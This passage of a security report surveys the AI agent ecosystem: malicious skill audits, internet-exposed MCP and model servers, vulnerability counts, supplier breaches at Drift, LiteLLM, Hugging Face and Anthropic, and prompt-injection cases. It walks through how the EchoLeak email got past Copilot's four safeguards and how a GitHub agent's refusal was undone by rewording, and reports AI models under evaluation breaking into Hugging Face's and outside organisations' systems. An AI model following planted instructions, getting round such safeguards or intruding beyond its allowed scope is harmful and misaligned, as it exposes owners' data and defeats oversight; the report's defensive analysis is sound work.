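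In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills to find out which were malicious. The team, which shared several members with the first, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026, and pattern matching flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container baited with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections and the files it opened. Two researchers then examined by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, including a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, had published more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

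*MalSkills* (2026) describes a third method, tested on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The method flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Patterns suggesting malice | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by hand | 0.16% |
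| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Malicious content, confirmed by hand | 0.27% |

The confirmed shares are minimums. Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they could have missed malware that waits for a certain date or user. But even if they missed nine malicious skills out of ten, the true share would be 1.6%, well below the 5.2% that pattern matching suggested a month earlier.

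Commercial scanners don't agree on which skills are dangerous. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, gathered 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. One scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, and another flagged 3.8% on a different marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

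Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 flagged cases and had a language model compare each skill with the GitHub project it came from. A skill that deletes files, for example, looks less alarming inside a well-documented disk-cleaning tool. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This figure may understate the risk, because an attacker could surround a malicious skill with a plausible project. The check was also designed to detect malice, so a careless skill would pass it. It left out ClawHub, whose skills don't come with a GitHub project and where researchers have found many of the confirmed malicious skills. Snyk, a security company that sells a skill scanner, confirmed 76 there by hand in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), including copies of the same skill under different names.

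*MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 told the user or the agent to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually the malware. The paper treats this as ordinary supply chain abuse in a new kind of package. That is right about the payload, but the delivery method is partly new because an agent may follow the installation instruction without anyone reading it.

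The way some marketplaces distribute skills also makes them vulnerable. Two of the marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied link to skills on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If a skill's author renames their GitHub account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a malicious skill at the address the marketplace still links to. The team found 121 skills exposed in this way, one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

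These findings don't establish that skills are worse than conventional add-ons. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 52,000 extensions for VS Code, a popular code editor, which found suspicious behaviour in 5.6%. That is close to their own figure of 5.2% for skills, but the two studies defined suspicious behaviour differently.

### MCP servers open to the internet

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that operators generally intend an MCP server to run on the user's own machine or inside a trusted network. Some operators put theirs on the public internet, where the server needs to check who is connecting. The first version of the protocol, released in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to do this. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, which gives a program an access token after the user approves.

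Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for remote MCP servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one the protocol's opening message and got a valid reply from 7,973. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication.

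The researchers then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone look up more than 5,000 business records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. So the 40.55% is a good estimate of how often operators leave out authentication, but not of how often this exposes something valuable.

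For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, including package registries and code-sharing sites. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed token. In the one scan where he counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, 106 of 464 (23%) met that description. Reading 91.8% as the share of unprotected servers would therefore overestimate it about fourfold, although Padilla notes that some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

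Padilla went further than Zhou and colleagues by sending test inputs to the servers' tools. After reviewing the strongest results by hand, he reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. These included SQL injection and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that only the server can reach, such as the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. In one case of request forgery, the main evidence was that the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the forbidden address, but not that an attacker could have got anything back.

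Within three days, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. It could also mean that many were short-lived demonstrations, which would be consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers and found that even with OAuth, each had at least one flaw, with 325 in all. The most common kind, present in 96.6% of the servers, concerned automatic registration. A conventional website usually deals with a few partner programs whose developers have signed up in advance, but an MCP server may have to accept any agent application a user chooses, so many servers let unknown programs register themselves. An attacker can misuse this to have a victim's token sent to the wrong place. Strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing 316 other servers, so weak servers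 are probably overrepresented among the 119.

### Counting exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it has no built-in authentication. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published the results of 293 days of scanning. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

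Far fewer were reachable at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Many hosts were on home or telecom networks, where a machine's address can change, so the total may count some computers several times. Similarly, Girnus and colleagues found that nearly 230,000 addresses had hosted Ollama at some point between September and December 2025, but only about 113,000 gave the expected answer to a simple status request.

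Newer figures cover more products. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software exposed on 164,088 servers in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. About 43% of the servers in the July count ran n8n, a program that automatically moves data between applications such as Slack, Google Drive and databases. Some of those servers may not be using AI, because n8n started as a general automation tool and its maker now markets it for AI.

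The second most common product was OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves and connect to their messages, files and accounts. Its developers also set it to accept only local connections by default and advise against exposing it to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, identified by the title of their control page.

*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares the 63% with a 4% rise in exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. The difference in speed is larger than these figures suggest, because Censys measured the 4% over a longer period, from 2024 to early 2026. But this compares a young product category with a mature one, and new software of any sort spreads quickly. Nobody has counted the n8n and Ollama servers behind firewalls, so the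 scans can't show whether people who run AI software are more careless than other operators or whether there are simply more of them each month.

Outdated versions give a somewhat better comparison. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The typical server was about four months behind the latest release, which isn't long by ordinary standards. Among servers running Cleo, a conventional file-transfer product, a median of 1.9% upgraded each month until a critical flaw became public in late 2024, when the rate jumped to 38.4%. Researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in n8n in about nine months, so an owner who updates at an ordinary pace quickly falls behind.

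Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, says that exposure does not prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in. The same caution applies to a September 2026 figure reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). Researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because an application can also require a password on its own login page.

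### What an open server gives an intruder

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent* that the risks of such servers are often "mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Their examples are missing passwords, configuration files that anyone can download and compromised software libraries, all of which would be familiar to someone who ran a web server twenty years ago. The paper comes from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent and presents the laboratory's own free scanner.

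What the intruder gains depends on the type of server:

- **A model server** provides free computing power, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. On many Ollama servers an intruder can also swap the model for another or rewrite its system prompt. Any assistant that relied on the server would then be taking its answers from the attacker's model.
- **A retrieval store** can reveal the documents in it. Girnus and colleagues found 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a database for retrieval. To protect privacy, they had a language model sort a sample of the documents by type and then discarded the text. The categories included personal information and company finances, but no human checked the sorting, and the researchers advise taking it "with a large pinch of salt".
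- **An MCP server** lets an intruder call its tools. Girnus and colleagues found 70 hosts offering the public a tool that runs database queries.
- **A workflow server** may let an intruder run code on the machine, if the workflow software includes steps that execute code.

An attacker who can call a tool directly can bypass the model. If the retailer's refund tool ran on an open MCP server, even an assistant whose model resisted 98% of prompt injections wouldn't prevent the attack. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the effort would be at its minimum and the probability of success close to 1. A conventional refund service without a password would be just as exposed.

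In Ollama, the "tool-calling" label means that a model can write a request for a tool, which a separate program has to carry out. SentinelOne says that 48% of Ollama hosts advertised tool-calling, a widely reported figure, and describes these hosts as able to execute code and reach other systems. That description overstates what intruders can do, because the scan couldn't tell how many hosts had such a program connected.

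People are scanning the internet for these servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors such scanning, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that analysts considered most of this activity reconnaissance. One busy scanner can account for thousands of sessions, so the figure doesn't show how many attackers there were. Scanners also look for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials on machines with no connection to AI. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports such probes in two weeks of logs from a small web host with a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic pages.

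### Credentials and permissions

An exposed server is more dangerous if it stores credentials for other systems. An n8n server needs credentials for every application it connects, so an intruder who takes it over may also get into the company's mail, files and databases. Attackers have also targeted these credentials through components. In January 2026 they published n8n add-ons that imitated genuine ones, and at least eight of these stole credentials while workflows ran.

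Gateways concentrate keys in the same way. Censys found that exposed copies of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, nearly doubled in nine months. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw that let them send commands to its database without logging in. A successful attack could reveal the organisation's keys for every model provider it used. (Attackers separately compromised LiteLLM's own software package, which is a supplier attack.)

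Skill authors sometimes publish keys by mistake. Holzbauer and colleagues searched the 238,180 skills in their dataset for credentials, tested what they found and identified 12 that worked, including keys for Google's Gemini, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs. That is about one working credential per 20,000 skills. An earlier analysis of 3,984 skills, which they cite, found lesser problems, such as keys written into the code or careless handling of credentials, in 36.8%. The rates differ largely because the earlier analysis included unsafe practices, while Holzbauer and colleagues counted only credentials that worked when tested.

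Holzbauer and colleagues suggest that skill authors are careful because they know everyone can read their code on GitHub. If so, little can be inferred about private files from the low number. Agents commonly read their keys from configuration files on a laptop or a company server, which a search of public skills doesn't cover. Live servers can leak keys as well. Padilla's automated tests flagged 18 of the 414 MCP servers for revealing tokens or other secrets, for instance in error messages.

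Excessive permissions are harder to measure from outside. An investigator has to compare what each token allows with what its owner has used it for, and only the organisation and its cloud provider have those records. An internet scan can show that a refund tool exists, but not whether its token allows refunds of £20 or £20,000, or whether anyone has used the tool in the past year.

Public evidence about permissions is limited. Padilla found 687 tools on MCP servers that let a caller run operating-system commands with no access control. A caller can use such a tool to do anything the server's own account can do, which is far from least privilege. Liu, Wang and colleagues labelled 94 of 1,218 skills as asking for more access than their purpose required. They deliberately filled that sample with unusual cases, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate for skills in general. Neither count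 covers the non-human identities inside a company, such as the support assistant's own account.

### Why published vulnerabilities are rising

Someone who finds a flaw in a product can have it entered in a public catalogue under a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. Girnus and colleagues searched the catalogue with keywords and had a language model check the matches. They counted 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Entries for all software rose 17.9%, so the AI-related share grew from 3.87% to 4.42%.

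Just over half of the 6,086 entries labelled "AI-related" from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Only 363 concern agents, although that group grew fastest, from 74 new entries in 2024 to 263 in 2025.

More entries can mean that software has become less safe, but they can also mean that there is more software or that more people are looking for flaws. In 2021 the AI count rose from 194 to 539, mostly because Google audited TensorFlow, its own machine-learning framework. Similarly, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. One coordinated audit produced the first 73, and 247 came in the last wave, after more researchers had joined. A less popular assistant with the same flaws might have had no advisories.

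Girnus and colleagues report that entries for MCP servers rose from none in 2024 to 95 in 2025. The count had to start near zero because the protocol came out only in November 2024. Searching for "MCP" is also unreliable because the abbreviation has other meanings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 catalogue entries, and only 24 turned out to be real vulnerabilities in MCP software. Girnus and colleagues' total of 102 MCP entries seems to have the same problem, because if 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024, the other seven must be older than the protocol.

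The entries describe familiar flaws. Cross-site scripting is the most common type, followed by other ways of getting a program to run an attacker's code. Yang, Zheng and colleagues say that the most serious risks for AI components are seldom of this kind, and they name open access and leaked keys among the main ones. The catalogue and the researchers can both be right, because the catalogue records mistakes by the people who wrote the software. It usually has no entry for a setup mistake, such as an operator putting Ollama on the internet without a password. In 2003, Howard and colleagues objected to counting security bulletins for the same reason.

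## Case reports: breaches through suppliers

Scans can show that a server is open, but usually not what an intruder does after getting in. Investigations of breaches can trace how the attacker got access, which credential the attacker took, which system that credential opened and what data was there. Four breaches between August 2025 and October 2026 involved both a supplier and an AI company or product, and most of the steps in those attacks were conventional.

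### Salesloft Drift: the tokens of hundreds of companies

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Companies can connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many keep records of customers, sales and support requests.

When an administrator approves the connection through OAuth, Salesforce gives Drift an access token and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Drift can therefore look up a visitor at any hour without anyone logging in. A thief who copies the tokens doesn't need the password or a phone code from the administrator, who has already passed those checks. Drift held such tokens for every customer that had connected it to Salesforce.

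Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google, that an attacker used these tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from one company's Salesforce records after another. The attacker also counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to collect credentials. Their report does not explain how the attacker got into Salesloft.

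Attackers can find credentials in support cases because people paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. A key from a support case could open a system that nobody had connected to Drift. The retailer's tickets carry the same risk, whether or not a model reads them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Each of the attacker's requests to Salesforce carried a valid token and appeared to come from an application that the customer had approved, so the attacker did not have to break into Salesforce or the individual organisations.

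On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Eight days later, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The email tokens worked only for accounts set up to use Drift, so the attacker could not read mail in a company's other accounts. Narrower permissions on the Salesforce tokens might also have limited the theft of Salesforce data, since a chat agent seldom needs to export thousands of support cases.

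The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". The description fits the supplier, but no reported step of the attack depended on a language model. A plain contact form that held the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker.

### LiteLLM: a security scanner as the way in

The LiteLLM gateway is also available as a software library that connects programs to more than 100 model providers. Its developers tested and published new versions through an automated build system that ran Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known flaws. By March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy.

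In *Security Townhall Updates*, Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three mistakes that let the attackers get from the scanner to the library. All the build steps ran in a shared environment, and the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there as fixed values. The build also did not pin the scanner, Trivy, to a version that someone had checked, so it ran a compromised one. The scanner could then read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

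The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March. They bypassed the normal release process, so the malware was never in LiteLLM's public source code, and a customer who reviewed that code would not have found it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, where programs often keep keys. It sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The first version had the malicious code in the gateway component. The second also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so a machine could be infected even if no program on it used LiteLLM.

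A gateway is a good target for such malware because it stores the keys for all of a company's model providers, and perhaps also the password for its usage database. Gateways also have a security benefit, since developers don't need their own copies of the keys and an administrator can replace a key in one place. But any code that runs inside the gateway can read all the keys. In this case the malware also took credentials unrelated to AI, and a stolen cloud credential may well do more damage than a stolen model key.

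### How long the malicious versions were available

Sources disagree on how long the compromised versions could be downloaded. In its own reports, LiteLLM puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stopped further downloads. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a second-hand summary, gives 11:25 as the time of the quarantine. Integrity360, a security company, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload, and the permanent deletion at 15:27. The deletion time is consistent with Dholakia and Jaff's statement that the packages were gone by 16:00.

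LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal, so it was closer to the events than Integrity360. For customers, though, the important period is 10:39 to 16:00. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the library from PyPI in that period may be affected, and advises anyone who received a malicious version to replace every credential on the machine.

Estimates of the number of organisations exposed also differ, from over 2,100 to over 2,500. Neither of LiteLLM's reports gives a count. The gap may come from different definitions of exposure, because an organisation could download a malicious version without running it, or run it on a machine with no useful credentials.

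Download figures don't measure the number of victims, because one automated build system can download the same library many times a day. BestHub reports 46,996 downloads of malicious versions in 46 minutes, and Trend Micro puts LiteLLM's total downloads at about 3.4 million on one day around that time. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, about 109,000 would fall in any 46 minutes, so roughly four in ten would have been of a malicious version. Many of the rest probably came from systems that had pinned an older version. LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, was safe because it had pinned an older version.

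Some people received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it and fetch it automatically. In BestHub's account, this happened to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, when an MCP plugin in his code editor reconnected and downloaded LiteLLM along with 77 other packages. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory, and he discovered the attack while investigating the crash. Integrity360 adds that the attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it.

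The effects spread beyond LiteLLM's users. Tom's Hardware reports that attackers used LiteLLM to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Data from Mercor showed how Anthropic named and organised its files. Another group used this to guess the online location of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model restricted to selected users, and gained access to it. Anthropic may never have installed the malicious library, but it shared information with a supplier that depended on LiteLLM.

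### What concentration changes

Drift stored credentials for many customers in one place, and LiteLLM did the same for many services. Storing credentials together can make thefts rarer but larger, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 700 companies each store their own Salesforce token, and each has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen. On average, seven companies lose a token each year. If all 700 leave their tokens with one supplier that also has a 1% chance per year of a break-in, the average is still seven a year (0.01 × 700), but all 700 companies lose their tokens at once, on average once every 100 years.

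Concentrating tokens at one supplier therefore increases the average loss only if it makes a break-in more likely. It could make one less likely, because a specialised supplier may protect tokens better than a small retailer would, but the supplier is also a more attractive target. If all the tokens are equally valuable, breaking into the supplier gives an attacker 700 times as much as breaking into one customer, so the supplier would have to be 700 times as hard to break into for Manadhata and Wing's damage potential-effort ratio to be the same for both.

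Cleanup can be easier when credentials are in one place. Salesloft and Salesforce shut the attacker out of every customer's Salesforce records on a single day, without waiting for hundreds of administrators to act, but they did so 12 days after the first known theft.

Payroll and hosting companies also hold credentials or data for many customers, so none of this is unique to AI. But AI products add new collections of keys, because an agent is more useful when it has access to more systems and a gateway is more useful when it covers more providers.

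### Hugging Face: a dataset that ran code

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. When someone uploads a dataset, the company's computers process it automatically. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation of their hacking abilities used this process to get into the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses to run code on a worker, one of the machines that process uploads. According to the company's later timeline, as summarised by the security company Elastic, one weakness let the dataset refer to files outside itself, so the worker returned some of its own files, including stored secrets. The other let the intruder run code through template injection, a familiar web flaw in which software treats submitted text as part of a template and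 carries out the commands in it.

The intruder had first tried to make the worker fetch internal addresses, as in the server-side request forgery that Padilla found in MCP servers. Hugging Face allowed datasets to load data only from approved addresses, so these attempts failed. The intruder then turned to the local files.

From the worker, the intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and computer clusters, and moved into several internal clusters. According to Elastic, the intruder carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two to three per minute. Hugging Face initially reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. In a later timeline, it narrowed the customer content accessed to five datasets with solutions to hacking tests for AI models. The company found no tampering with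 the public models, datasets or software packages that other organisations download from it. The breach therefore stopped at the supplier, but if the intruder had altered a popular model, the effects could have spread to that model's users.

Hugging Face wrote that its data-processing pipeline is where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". However, many conventional services also open strangers' files, and websites that resize photographs or convert documents have had comparable flaws for decades. A risk more particular to AI is that datasets, unlike most photographs, have often included code or detailed settings for loading them. Some model files can similarly run code when opened.

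The investigation also revealed a less obvious dependence on suppliers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

### Anthropic: researchers in the business software

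Anthropic was the victim in the October 2026 case. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Its researchers ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports, from Cathedral's draft account, that AI agents found ways into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours through commercial software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Nobody has publicly named the software suppliers or the flaws, or said whether the agents used stolen credentials.

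Anthropic confirms the intrusion but disputes its importance. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, gives the fullest version of its reply. Anthropic said that the researchers reached a limited part of its business systems, including some customers' and partners' contact details and basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its models' parameters. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

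The company also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral maintains that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. Its draft report presents the findings as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

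Both companies have an interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic's customers trust it with confidential text. Anthropic told the *Post* that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it tried the suppliers' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the 12 hours may cover only the approach that worked. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the rest went unnoticed until then.

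Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He considered the problem significant and said that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although applications connected to a company's systems are difficult for everyone.

### What the AI products contributed

The table marks each link in the four chains as conventional or specific to AI.

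| Case | First access | Credential taken | Next system reached | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Not explained by Google | Conventional: OAuth tokens | Conventional: customers' Salesforce records and some email | Conventional: business records, passwords and keys |
| LiteLLM | Conventional: a compromised scanner | Conventional: publishing credentials | Partly AI: machines with a model library installed | Partly AI: cloud and database credentials, any model provider keys |
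| Hugging Face | Partly AI: a dataset processed automatically | Conventional: cloud and cluster credentials | Conventional: internal clusters | AI: solutions to tests for AI models |
| Anthropic | Conventional: flaws in business software | None reported | Conventional: sales, HR and IT systems | Mostly conventional: salaries, transcripts and contact details |

The four attacks did not require a model to follow a planted instruction, and they would probably have worked against conventional products with the same permissions and flaws.

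On 27 March, three days after the attack on LiteLLM, the same group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs places both attacks in a single campaign that had already reached Trivy, the npm registry and the security company Checkmarx, and PyPI covers both in one incident report. In each case, the attackers uploaded credential-stealing malware to the genuine project. Telnyx responded by adopting Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones (Akamai, 2026). LiteLLM planned the same change. Since the same method worked against a telephone library, LiteLLM's connection with AI explains little about how the attackers got in, but more about which keys they could find afterwards.

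Supplier attacks that involve no AI can be much larger than these. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had put a backdoor into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update, though the attackers went further into only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies. The backdoor went unnoticed for months. Like Drift, Orion was useful to attackers because it had wide access to its customers' systems. Its customers, like LiteLLM's users, received the malicious code through a source they trusted.

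AI products made some of the breaches worse. Drift had broad, standing access to customer records. A breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, began similarly. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that a hacker compromised an employee's account through a breached AI platform and used it to enter Vercel's systems. LiteLLM held a collection of provider keys and was a dependency of many agent tools. At Hugging Face, a process ran code because of what was in a dataset. Anthropic's case was connected with AI mainly because it is an AI company. A law firm with the same sales and HR software would have been open to the same attack.

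AI played a larger part on the attackers' side, since AI agents carried out the intrusions at Hugging Face and Anthropic. Agents can try many routes with little effort, which raises the chance that someone finds a flaw in any system, whether or not it contains a model. This makes neglected supplier software riskier, though the victims' AI products did not create the danger.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

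These cases support Van Tuyl's view that attackers mostly exploit old mistakes, but they cannot show how often attackers do so, because a breach becomes a case report only if someone notices it, investigates it and publishes the result.

Whether anyone notices a breach can depend on luck. Trend Micro points out that without the bug in the LiteLLM malware, the attackers might still be collecting credentials unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into three outside organisations during tests. The Record reports that none of the three had detected the intrusions, which Anthropic discovered by reviewing its own records.

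Conventional attacks may also be easier to recognise than attacks that depend on a model. Investigators could search for LiteLLM 1.82.7 by its version number, and for the Drift attacker by the network addresses the requests came from. If a planted instruction leads the retailer's assistant to pay a refund, the records show the assistant's usual account making a permitted payment, and an accountant might write off the loss as an ordinary false claim. Published cases could therefore underrepresent attacks that depend on a model.

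Breaches at large suppliers are more likely to become public. Hugging Face and LiteLLM had to warn many users, and the Drift thefts affected hundreds of companies. A retailer that loses a few thousand pounds through its own assistant may tell nobody outside the company. The Cathedral intrusion, by contrast, became public because a security company had set out to find a weakness at a famous AI laboratory. It shows that a skilled team could get in, but it is not evidence that criminals had done so.

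The label "AI" also affects which cases people collect. Reporters called the Drift thefts an attack through an AI agent, but a similar theft from a payroll company would not appear in a list of AI incidents. Every case on such a list involves an AI product, whether or not the AI contributed to the breach. To learn whether AI suppliers are riskier than others, researchers would need to know how many companies use each kind of supplier and how many of those companies were breached through one, including breaches that nobody reported.

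## Case reports: assistants that followed an attacker's instructions

The thefts through Drift and LiteLLM would have worked even if neither product had anything to do with language models. In other cases, the attack depended on the model, which followed instructions in a stranger's text using its owner's permissions. Some of these cases had real victims, but in others, including the best known, researchers only showed that an attack was possible.

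### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, documents and chats. It retrieves relevant passages from them, as the retailer's assistant does. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to this material by sending an email.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that a single email could make Copilot disclose internal data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot's answer could then disclose some of the other data it had retrieved for that employee.

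Microsoft had safeguards against this. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past them one after another:

- A classifier was supposed to recognise instructions planted in outside content, but it missed the ones in the email.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.
- The answer could include an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. The address of the image contained the stolen data.
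- A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

Four layers offer less protection against an attacker who studies them than against one who guesses blindly. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one blind attempt in 10,000 would get through. An attacker who studies the layers separately needs to find one gap in each, and can then send the same email to many companies. After that, success depends on chance only in whether Copilot retrieves the email and the model follows its instructions.

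EchoLeak was a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies were using with its standard settings. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers didn't have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* adds that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had accessed sensitive data.

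### The same pattern in 2026

More than a year later, researchers were still finding flaws similar to EchoLeak. In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a flaw in a GitHub agent that automates work on software projects. Cross (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* that an attacker only had to post an issue (a public bug report or request) on one of an organisation's public projects. The agent could read all the organisation's projects, including private ones, and the issue could make it reveal private code. The agent refused at first, but adding a single linking word to the request made it comply.

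Least privilege would have prevented most of the harm in this case. An agent that answers issues on a public project has no obvious need to read private projects, and without that access it would have revealed nothing secret when it eventually followed the attacker's instructions.

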